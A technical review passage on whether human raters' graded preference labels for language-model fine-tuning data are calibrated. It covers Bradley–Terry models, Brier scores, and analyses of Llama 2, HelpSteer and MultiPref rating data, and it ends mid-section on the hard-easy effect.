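# Eliciting Calibrated Rater Confidence for Preference-Based Fine-Tuning Data

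## What is a graded preference label, and when is it calibrated?

Language models are often trained in part on human preferences. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Training on many such comparisons makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that people pick. A label that records only the winner is a hard label, but many datasets also record how strongly the rater preferred it. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback shows two common answer scales. One has five points and runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other, from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, has eight points and no tie, so the rater has to favor one response.

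A graded label is any label that records more than which response the rater preferred, such as "slightly better" or "80% sure". If a developer turns the grade into a probability between 0 and 1 and trains the model towards that number, the grade becomes a soft label. But according to Lambert, nearly everyone reduces the scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Whether to make more use of the grade depends on whether it is accurate. If raters say they are "80% sure" of a hundred judgments, about eighty of those judgments should turn out to be correct. Raters are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Much of the difficulty with graded labels arises because it isn't obvious what makes a choice between two poems correct, as it is for a weather forecast.

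### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all training on comparisons rests on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of beating another depends on their relative strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ turns this into

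$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it can be calculated from the probability.

A reward model is a network that gives each response such a score, and developers fit it by maximizing the probability of the recorded winners under the formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its score for a response is how much more probable the model makes that response than a fixed reference copy does.

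Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a hard label records which response is preferred but not by how much. A hundred votes on the same comparison would show the size of the preference, since 88 wins out of 100 imply a gap of about 2 between the responses' scores. But large preference datasets typically have only one vote or a handful per comparison. Taken alone, a single win is best fit by a probability of 1, which means an infinite gap. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that training doesn't produce infinite gaps because a neural network has to give similar responses similar scores. The model therefore learns about size only indirectly, and what it learns can be weak or noisy. A graded label is meant to supply the size directly, from the rater who has just read both responses.

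### Four things a rater may mean

Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Nearly every rater will pick the clean one and call it slightly better. Now suppose one response is long and thorough and the other is two sentences. Half of the raters find the long one much better, and the other half find it much worse. Strength of preference and agreement among raters are therefore different quantities, and a rater who answers "very sure" on a scale labelled "confidence" may be thinking of either.

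Divisive comparisons of this kind are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes in two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per comparison) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least one rater significantly preferred the first response and at least one other significantly preferred the second. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so a significant preference there means a difference of at least two points. One disputed MultiPref comparison paired a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The researchers also sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause. Length contributed to 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed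 to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts, so more careful raters would not remove it.

A rater who reports 95% confidence might also mean that they have a 95% chance of making the same choice again tomorrow. This can be true even when raters as a group split evenly, because it describes only that rater. Koriat (2013), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, asked 41 students 60 everyday questions, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat, and repeated the questions five times over two days that were a week apart. The students repeated their first answer 97% of the time on average, and their confidence in the first answer predicted whether they would repeat it.

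Koriat's explanation is that people answer by calling up a small sample of considerations, and are more confident the more consistently the sample favours one answer. If 70% of all the considerations in someone's head favour swimming over jogging, a sample of seven will favour swimming by at least six to one about 33% of the time, and jogging by that much only 0.4% of the time. Strong confidence therefore goes mostly with the choice the person usually makes. On this account, a person's confidence is a guess about how likely they are to make the same choice again.

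Responses from language models are harder to judge than pets, and the repeat rates are lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days to judge 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". Stronger preferences were repeated more often, as one would hope, but with groups this small the 15-point difference could be chance.

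Other judgments about responses are steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that raters' scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. The correlation between different raters' scores ranged from 0.69 for judgments about form to 0.45 for judgments about meaning. The two measures use different units and can't be compared directly, but they are consistent with people agreeing with themselves more than with one another.

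Confidence can also be compared with correctness when an outside standard exists, such as whether code runs or which answer a physician identifies as dangerous. Confidence is a poor guide to correctness when most people make the same mistake. In perceptual judgments that had a correct answer, Koriat (2011) found that confidence followed how widely others shared a choice, not whether it was correct. The 2013 study found a similar pattern in its last round, when students predicted which option most of the others would prefer. Their more confident predictions were more often right on questions that most students predicted correctly, but more often wrong on questions that most got wrong. If a fluent but false response fools most raters, high stated confidence would then accompany the wrong choice.

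| What "confidence" may mean | How to check it | The typo | Long against short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who would agree | Votes of other raters | Near 100% | About 50% |
| Chance of repeating one's own choice | The same rater, later | Near 100% | High if the rater's taste is settled |
| Chance of being right by an outside standard | An expert or a known fact | Near 100% | No answer until someone sets a standard |
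| How much better the winner is | No frequency corresponds to it | Slightly | Much, in both directions |

The first three rows are probabilities, and each has its own reference judgment, which is the answer the rater is checked against. A stated 90% can be accurate for one reference judgment and much too high for another. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites rates of agreement between raters of 76% for a dataset of summaries and 73% for general instructions. If raters are calibrated, their average stated confidence equals their average rate of agreement, so on data like these, raters who are 90% sure on average must be overconfident about agreeing with other raters. They may still be accurate about what they themselves would choose next week.

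### When strength can stand in for probability

Stated strength, the fourth row, has to be converted before anyone can use it as a probability. The Bradley–Terry formula, in which a larger gap between two options always gives a higher chance of winning, provides a valid conversion only if the noise in people's judgments is the same everywhere.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write out what happens otherwise. Let the value that a rater perceives in a response be its score plus a random error, and let the size of that error, $q$, depend on the prompt. With the error distribution that underlies Bradley–Terry, the formula becomes

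$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q}\right).$$

A gap of 2 gives 88% when $q = 1$, as before, but 62% when $q = 4$. The typo comparison is consistent with a small gap and even smaller noise, since a gap of 0.2 with $q = 0.05$ gives 98%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fixes $q$ at 1, so it would need a gap of 4 to give 98%, twenty times the real gap.

Collecting more votes can't distinguish a large gap under heavy noise from a small gap under light noise, because multiplying the gap and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Raters' reports of how strongly they prefer a response could in principle distinguish the two cases, provided that "much better" means the same size of gap on every prompt.

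The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) state the problem more generally in *Time Will Tell*. Without some assumption about the noise, we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies, not even their direction. Suppose 60% of raters find response A better by 1 point and 40% find response B better by 3 points. A wins the vote, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on the votes would give it the higher score, but B is better by 0.6 points on average. The "noise" here is a real difference between people. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the same mathematics also covers slips of perception within one person and tastes that drift over time, so a single formula can fail to distinguish the first two rows of the table.

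*Sources of confidence in value-based choice* provides direct evidence that noise varies. In its experiment, people rated items twice and then chose between them. They picked their higher-rated item more consistently when the two items' ratings were further apart, as Bradley–Terry would predict. Even after controlling for that distance, their choices were less consistent when their two ratings of the same item differed more.

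*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two more ways in which people depart from the model. Their preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce this. Raters can also fall into types with different tastes, and identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses because votes on pairs don't contain enough information.

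A rough model like Bradley–Terry can still rank responses well. But a developer who reads "much better" as 95% is making an assumption about noise, and someone should check that figure against votes.

### Measuring calibration and resolution

To check calibration, we first choose a reference judgment. Let $f$ be the probability that the rater gave to the response they chose, and let $o$ be 1 if the reference matches that choice and 0 if it doesn't. The rater is calibrated if, among all judgments with the same $f$, the average of $o$ equals $f$.

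A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the observed rate of agreement against stated confidence, with one point for each confidence level. Calibrated answers lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. Expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each level weighted by its number of judgments.

A rater can easily be calibrated without being informative. A rater who agrees with the reference 67% of the time and reports 67% confidence in every judgment is perfectly calibrated, but these ratings don't distinguish clear comparisons from toss-ups. They lack resolution, the extent to which agreement rates differ between judgments given different confidence.

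Shen and colleagues found the same problem in reward models, which also produce probabilities. They swapped the winner and the loser in 30% of the training comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset. The resulting model's calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, even though the labels were worse, because its probabilities had moved towards 50%. Anyone who compares ways of asking for confidence by calibration error alone therefore risks rewarding raters for keeping their confidence close to 50%.

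The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes both properties into account. It is the average of $(f-o)^2$ over all judgments, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. It also gives its best expected value to an honest report, which is why schemes for paying raters use it. Group the $N$ judgments by stated confidence, with $n_k$ judgments at level $f_k$, an agreement rate of $\bar o_k$ at that level and a rate of $\bar o$ overall. The score then splits exactly into

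$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The last term depends only on how often raters agree with the reference overall, so for a given set of judgments, the confidence answers cannot change it. Miscalibration raises the score and resolution lowers it. A method of asking for confidence can improve either calibration or resolution while worsening the other.

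### An example with 300 judgments

Imagine 300 judgments, 100 each at a stated confidence of 60%, 75% and 95%. The reference agrees with 58, 66 and 78 of them.

| Stated confidence | Agreement | Distance from diagonal | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 of 100 | 2 points | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 75% | 66 of 100 | 9 points | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| 95% | 78 of 100 | 17 points | 0.201 | 0.172 |
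| All | 202 of 300 | 9.3 points on average | 0.226 | 0.213 |

The raters are overconfident, and increasingly so as their stated confidence rises. Their expected calibration error is 0.093. Their Brier score is 0.226, which is worse than the 0.220 they would have got by answering "67%" every time.

The answers still carry information, since agreement climbs from 58% to 78% as stated confidence rises, but miscalibration outweighs that information in the score. Uncertainty contributes 0.220, resolution subtracts 0.007, and miscalibration adds 0.012. Replacing each answer with the agreement rate observed at that confidence level, so that "95%" becomes 78%, removes the miscalibration and leaves the resolution unchanged. The score then drops to 0.213, which is better than the score for the constant answer.

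That last figure is slightly optimistic, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same judgments. With 100 judgments per level, an observed rate has a standard error of four to five points, so chance could explain the 2-point shortfall at the bottom level, but the 17-point shortfall at the top is far too large for that.

Correction improves the score only slightly, from 0.220 to 0.213, because these raters can only tell a 58% comparison from a 78% one, and no correction will let them make finer distinctions. Treating every hard label as certain would score 0.327 on the same 300 judgments, far worse than even the uncorrected answers.

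The error at the top of the scale is larger in reward-model scores than it looks in percentages. Under Bradley–Terry, a 95% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 2.94, and a 78% chance to a gap of 1.27. A soft label that uses the rater's 95% unadjusted therefore trains the model toward more than twice the gap that the votes support. At the bottom of the scale, where the raters' 60% corresponds to 58% in the votes, the gaps are 0.41 and 0.32. The raters put the three groups in the right order but overstated the differences between them.

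## Do raters' stated strengths in existing preference data predict agreement?

Checking whether graded labels are calibrated requires both the rater's grade and a second judgment of the same comparison. Few large preference datasets have both, and teams that collected several votes per comparison have often deleted the ones that disagreed. A handful of datasets still allow some version of the check, but its value depends on how the developers asked for the grade and what they did with the answers.

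### The questions and what became of the answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Raters used a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that summary A was better than summary B, or the reverse. Before seeing the post, they wrote down how they understood each summary, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could see how often raters agreed.

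Later datasets mostly record how much better the chosen response is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in which raters had to pick a response and then rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest level mixes strength with confidence, because it covers both raters who are certain that one response is negligibly better and raters who have no idea which is better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes nearly the same scale, but its lowest level is "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure.

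In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. Each rater either declared a tie or said whether the preferred response was slightly or significantly better.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 raters first scored each response separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same raters then compared the two responses directly. They chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification. A seventh option was that neither response was valid. The developers left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice. When they averaged the votes, 22% of the comparisons still came out at zero, with raters split between slight preferences in opposite directions.

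*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same options for its 40,476 comparisons, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Like HelpSteer2, it had three to five raters per comparison.

| Data | What the rater reported | What the developers did with the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Confidence, on nine points | Used it to select the labels for choosing between reward models |
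| Llama 2 | Strength, four levels | Trained reward models to leave larger gaps where labels were stronger |
| Llama 3 | Strength, four levels | Trained on the top two levels and discarded the rest |
| MultiPref | Slightly or significantly better, or a tie | Combined the four votes |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Strength, three levels, no tie | Averaged the three votes closest to one another |

Developers disagree about whether to keep weak preference labels. Meta discarded comparisons rated "slightly better" or "marginally better" when it trained Llama 3, but Stiennon and colleagues kept their low-confidence labels because removing them made the reward model less accurate.

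### The same words from different raters

HelpSteer3 shows how differently groups of raters can use the same scale. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the raters for the general, science and code subsets, where the overall labels cluster near "better" for one response or the other. Another company, Translated, supplied the raters for the multilingual subset, where the overall labels cluster around a tie.

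Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023.

Neither reason fits all the data by itself, as a comparison with HelpSteer2 shows.

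| Subset | Raters supplied by | Source of prompts | Labels cluster near | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | A tie | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better" | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better" | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better" | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | A tie | 1.70 |

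HelpSteer2 and the code subset share a vendor and a source of prompts, but their labels are distributed differently. The two also differ in other ways. For example, the code raters needed work experience in software engineering, and the responses they rated came from newer models. We can't tell from the distributions alone whether some raters used stronger words for the same difference or saw larger differences.

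A developer who wants to convert stated strengths into probabilities has to know whether different groups of raters use the words the same way. If Translated's raters say "slightly better" where Scale AI's raters would say "better", any fixed conversion will be wrong for at least one of the groups. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing signals of strength only within sets of answers where they should mean the same thing, such as one rater's answers. Within each set, the signal only has to rank the comparisons correctly.

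The meaning of a grade could also drift over time. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. Raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. Meta's data had another source of change, because the company gave raters more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved.

### Agreement with researchers

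The OpenAI researchers sometimes judged comparisons themselves and used their judgments as a reference for the raters'. For each rater, they looked for a confidence threshold above which they could expect the rater to agree with them 80% of the time on average. This threshold might be just past the middle of the scale for one rater and near the end for another.

Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time across the whole training set. The high-confidence labels agreed 80% of the time, so stated confidence had some resolution, and the remaining labels must have agreed less often than average. If the high-confidence labels made up half of the data, for instance, the other half would have agreed only about 66% of the time.

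The thresholds can't show whether raters' confidence was calibrated, because the researchers chose the 80% figure and then found the confidence level that went with it. No rater had claimed to be 80% sure. An average of 80% agreement above the threshold could also combine labels that agree 70% of the time with labels that agree 90% of the time.

The reference was itself noisy. On a subset of comparisons that the researchers had judged most often, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Suppose each researcher matches some consensus answer with the same probability $q$, independently of the others and on every comparison. Two researchers agree when both match the consensus or both miss it, so

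$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73, \qquad q \approx 0.84.$$

Under these assumptions, a rater who gave the consensus answer every time would agree with a single researcher only 84% of the time. The 80% threshold is close to that ceiling. A rater who reported 95% confidence and was right about the consensus would look overconfident because the researcher made mistakes.

A better reference is possible. Researchers' agreement with one another rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Using the most common answer from three raters, instead of a single rater's answer, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

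### Agreement with a reward model

The clearest evidence that agreement rises with stated strength comes from Meta, which used reward models as the second judge. Meta trained one model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested whether they gave the higher score to the response the rater had picked, using 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch of data. The table shows the accuracy that *Llama 2* reports for each model on its own kind of comparison, and the score gap that would produce that accuracy under the Bradley–Terry model.

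| Rater's label | Helpfulness | Gap | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 94.3% | 2.81 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 76.3% | 1.17 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 65.7% | 0.65 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 55.3% | 0.21 |
| All | 63.2% | | 64.5% | |

Accuracy falls at every step down the scale for both kinds of judgment. The models hadn't trained on these votes, so memorization can't explain the pattern. *Llama 2* reports that human raters also agree more when the responses are more distinct.

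These percentages measure a reward model's accuracy, not how often a second rater would agree. The model's errors lower its accuracy, but a model that has learned the average preferences of many raters may predict a vote better than any single rater could. Raters and models may also both favor an obvious feature, such as length, that makes the difference between two responses look large.

The accuracies in the safety column may also be inflated. Meta left out every comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that safer responses should win, and a safety model would probably have contradicted many of those votes.

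Even with these reservations, the figures are a reason not to use one fixed conversion table. "Significantly better" corresponds to 81% in one column and 94% in the other, where the gap in scores is also about twice as large. The spacing between levels differs too. Some training methods space the three levels from "slightly better" upwards equally, with values of 1, 2 and 3. The helpfulness gaps are fairly close to this, with a ratio of 1 to 1.6 to 3.2, but the safety gaps have a ratio of 1 to 1.8 to 4.3.

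Overall accuracy in the safety column was only 64.5%, so at most 44% of the safety comparisons could have been in the top two levels. A developer who kept only these levels, as Meta later did for Llama 3, would have discarded more than half of the safety data.

### Agreement with the same rater later

Repeat judgments by the same rater test whether strong preferences are also stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters chose the same response again 73.9% of the time after rating it "much better" (34 of 46) and 58.6% of the time after rating it "slightly better" (17 of 29).

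The difference is 15.3 percentage points. Treating the judgments as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.739 \times 0.261}{46} + \frac{0.586 \times 0.414}{29}} \approx 0.112,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about −7 to +37 points. The interval includes zero, so the study can't rule out that slight preferences are just as stable as strong ones. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since ten people supplied all the judgments and each of them may be generally steady or generally fickle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, a study would need roughly 150 repeats at each level, and more if each person supplied many of them.

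The scale had a midpoint, "about the same", and a rater who moved there the second time counted as not repeating the choice. Someone who had first said "slightly better" was only one step away from the midpoint. The 41.4% of choices that weren't repeated can therefore include moves to the midpoint as well as reversals, so the 58.6% rate isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

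The comparisons were also atypical, because each participant judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, and the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially. People might be less consistent when the responses are more similar.

### How the HelpSteer filter produces agreement

The released votes in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are nearly useless for testing whether strong votes agree more, because of how the developers cleaned the data. The two datasets otherwise look like the best places to test this, since several people judged each comparison on a detailed scale.

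The usual summary of agreement for scales like this is weighted kappa. It compares the distance between two raters' votes on the same comparison with the distance expected by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average squared distance between two votes on the same comparison, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average for votes paired at random across the dataset. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Squaring makes large disagreements count heavily. But kappa falls no more when two raters slightly prefer opposite responses than when both prefer the same response, one slightly and the other strongly. Kappa is therefore a poor measure of how often raters pick the same winner.

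Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw votes in HelpSteer2's direct comparisons. They then kept the three closest votes on each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons where those three were still more than 2 points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons with an overall preference of zero raised it further to 0.878. They interpret this as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

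If the six options are numbered −3, −2 and −1 for the first response and 1, 2 and 3 for the second, two votes for the same response are never more than 2 points apart. Two votes for different responses are at least 2 points apart, and exactly 2 apart only if they are −1 and 1. Three votes therefore pass the filter only if they all favor the same response or are all "slightly better".

Listing the cases confirms this. Ignoring the order of the raters, there are 56 possible sets of three votes. In 20 of them the raters agree on the winner, and all 20 pass. In the other 36 they disagree, and only (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) pass. Their averages round to zero, so the last step removes them. After that step, the remaining votes on any comparison agree on the winner, however much the raters originally disagreed.

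With five raters, the filter can't remove any comparison, because at least three must favor the same response and their votes are always within 2 points of one another. For example, if the votes are 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3, the filter keeps the three 3s and the comparison becomes a unanimous "much better".

Suppose that three raters choose among the six options by rolling a die. Of the 216 equally likely outcomes, 60 pass the filter. Among those, the average squared distance between votes on the same comparison is 1.47, compared with 8.6 for votes paired at random, so kappa is 0.83. If the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two, because there is no option between them, kappa is 0.76. Removing the comparisons that average to zero raises the two kappas to 0.86 and 0.77.

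HelpSteer2 reports kappas of 0.843 and 0.878 after filtering, but random ratings put through the same filter would give kappas not much lower. With three votes per comparison, if the raters had been guessing, the filter would have removed 72% of comparisons and the raw kappa would have been zero instead of 0.489. The raw kappa is therefore the better measure of how much the raters agreed.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

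Khorasani and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to test whether stronger votes predict more agreement. They withheld one rater's vote on a comparison. If the remaining votes all favored the same response, the researchers averaged the strengths of those votes and checked whether the withheld vote favored that response too.

They did this for 7,165 withheld votes in their development data. The last column of the table shows what three raters voting at random would score on the same test if their votes first went through the HelpSteer filter.

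| Average strength of the other votes | Withheld votes | Agreement | Agreement with dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

HelpSteer3 uses the same filter as HelpSteer2 but keeps comparisons that average zero. Under this filter, a dissenting vote can remain in the data only if all three votes are "slightly better". If either of the other two votes is stronger, the withheld vote must agree with them, because the filter would otherwise have removed the set. The two figures of 100% therefore follow from the filter and would be the same whatever the raters thought.

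This argument assumes that the released file contains only the votes that the filter kept. Wang and colleagues describe removing the outlying votes, and the audit's own counts confirm it. If every comparison has exactly three votes, a unanimous one supplies three votes to the test, because any of them can be withheld. A split one supplies only one, the dissenter, since withholding either of the others leaves a disagreement. Let $U$ be the number of unanimous comparisons and $S$ the number of split ones. The audit drew its 7,165 votes from 2,467 comparisons, so

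$$U + S = 2467, \qquad 3U + S = 7165,$$

which gives $U = 2349$ and $S = 118$. There should therefore be 118 dissenting votes, all in the weakest group. Taking 118 from 3,236 leaves an agreement rate of 96.35%, exactly the figure that Khorasani and colleagues found.

The middle group provides another check. The only average of two whole-number votes strictly between 1.5 and 2.5 is 2, and the average strength in that group is 2.000. If the file had contained a fourth or fifth vote for many comparisons, averages such as 1.67 and 2.33 would also have appeared.

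The statistical tests don't establish that raters' stated strengths predict agreement. Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32), and the difference was similar, at 4.2 points, in the larger training portion. When Khorasani and colleagues shuffled the strengths among comparisons 10,000 times, no shuffle matched the observed correlation. But shuffling tests whether strength and agreement are unrelated in the released data, and the filter makes them related regardless of how raters behave. Even the dice rolls give a difference of 10 points, which is larger than the one in the real data.

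Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't establish calibration and that the 100% figures apply only where the other raters agree. The filter weakens the result further, because it leaves no evidence that strong votes agree more than weak ones.

One figure from the audit does depend on the raters, namely how often a third rater opposed two "slightly better" votes. The average strength in the weakest group was 1.229, so both other votes were "slightly better" in about 1,750 of its 3,236 cases. The third rater opposed them in 118 of these, or roughly 7%. The true rate must be higher, since a third rater who called the other response "better" or "much better" can't appear in the file.

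### A pattern that survives the filter

HelpSteer2's overall labels contain a better clue that weak preferences are less reliable. Raters preferred Response 2 slightly more often than Response 1, and Wang and colleagues consider two explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favored the response they read last.

The tilt toward Response 2 is mostly in the weak labels. Raters called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of comparisons and Response 1 in 14.8%, so Response 2 received 56% of the slight preferences. They preferred Response 2 more than slightly in 23.1% of comparisons and Response 1 in 21.7%, so Response 2 received only 52% of the stronger preferences. With about 9,100 comparisons, the difference between 56% and 52% is too large to attribute to chance.

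If the second responses had simply been better on average, the stronger labels should favor them at least as much as the weaker labels do. The pattern fits better with reading order influencing close calls and rarely changing clear ones. This evidence is indirect, since nobody showed the same pair to raters in both orders, but the filter doesn't create the pattern, because the HelpSteer rules treat the two responses symmetrically.

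### Disagreement before filtering

Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that the HelpSteer2 filter had removed. They found that raters disagreed about the winner, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figures come from the separate scores, which is why this kappa differs from the 0.489 for direct comparisons.

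Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 28% of the MultiPref comparisons and 63% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues classed as diverging. The 100% agreement in the filtered HelpSteer3 data does not show how often a second rater would support a strong vote.

These counts show that strong votes can be divisive, but not whether they are more divisive than weak ones. Testing that would require withholding each vote in turn and comparing agreement rates across strength levels, as in the HelpSteer3 audit. The individual votes make this test possible without the filter.

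Cleaning the data by removing unreliable raters instead of unusual votes can also change the answer, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position*. They study ratings from 0 to 100, not comparisons. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Even an extreme score can evidently be what Ghafouri and colleagues call a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no real opinion to report.

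In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the raters who were most inconsistent across similar prompts flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistency was not random noise that averages out.

Filtering raters by consistency may favor severe raters, however good or bad their judgment is, because a person who rates nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filtered verdicts are therefore not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

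### Ranking comparisons and assigning probabilities

The evidence supports using stated strength to rank comparisons from doubtful to clear. Meta's held-out votes show the expected order at all four levels, and OpenAI's researchers could use confidence to identify more reliable labels. The repeat judgments are consistent with this but too few to be conclusive. Ranking is safest within one rater's answers, or at least one vendor's, since nobody has shown that "better" means the same thing across groups.

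These datasets give much less support for attaching a probability to each level. None of the raters stated a probability, so we can call them overconfident or underconfident only after a developer turns their words into numbers. If Meta had read "significantly better" as 95%, that would have been about right for safety and 14 points too high for helpfulness, judged by its reward models. For most of these datasets, we don't know how often a second person would agree at each level.

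Measuring the missing rates wouldn't take much data. About 900 independent second votes at one strength level would estimate an agreement rate near 70% to within 3 points, and MultiPref alone has about 40,000 votes. The developer would need to use unfiltered votes and repeat the measurement after changing the vendor, the instructions or the models that write the responses.

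## How well calibrated are forecasters, experts and crowd workers?

Preference raters rarely state a probability, but psychologists and meteorologists have spent decades checking other people's stated probabilities. Most of the people they studied answered questions with a definite answer, and some learned the answer soon afterwards. Preference raters usually have neither advantage, so their calibration could be worse, or different in kind.

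### Two-choice questions and the hard-easy effect

In the classic experiment, which is much like preference rating, a person reads a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, picks one, and states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty). Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results in which people are right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%.

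*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early experiments and found overconfidence in most tasks. It also found that people act as though they can distinguish far more degrees of uncertainty than they can. In two tasks, deciding whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a picture and predicting whether a stock would rise, accuracy was close to chance (53% and 47%) and unrelated to confidence.

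Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran 16 two-choice experiments. Average confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across the experiments (0.91) but varied much less. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence changes to underconfidence at an accuracy of roughly 75%.

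Raters agree with one another on about 73% to 76% of comparisons in the datasets that Shen and colleagues cite. That is close to the accuracy at which people answering general-knowledge questions shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. If preference raters behave the same way, their confidence could look about right on average while being too high on close comparisons and too low on clear ones.

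### How much of the effect is an artifact?

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that psychologists had accepted the hard-easy effect too uncritically. They give several reasons why it would appear even if people judged their own knowledge well.

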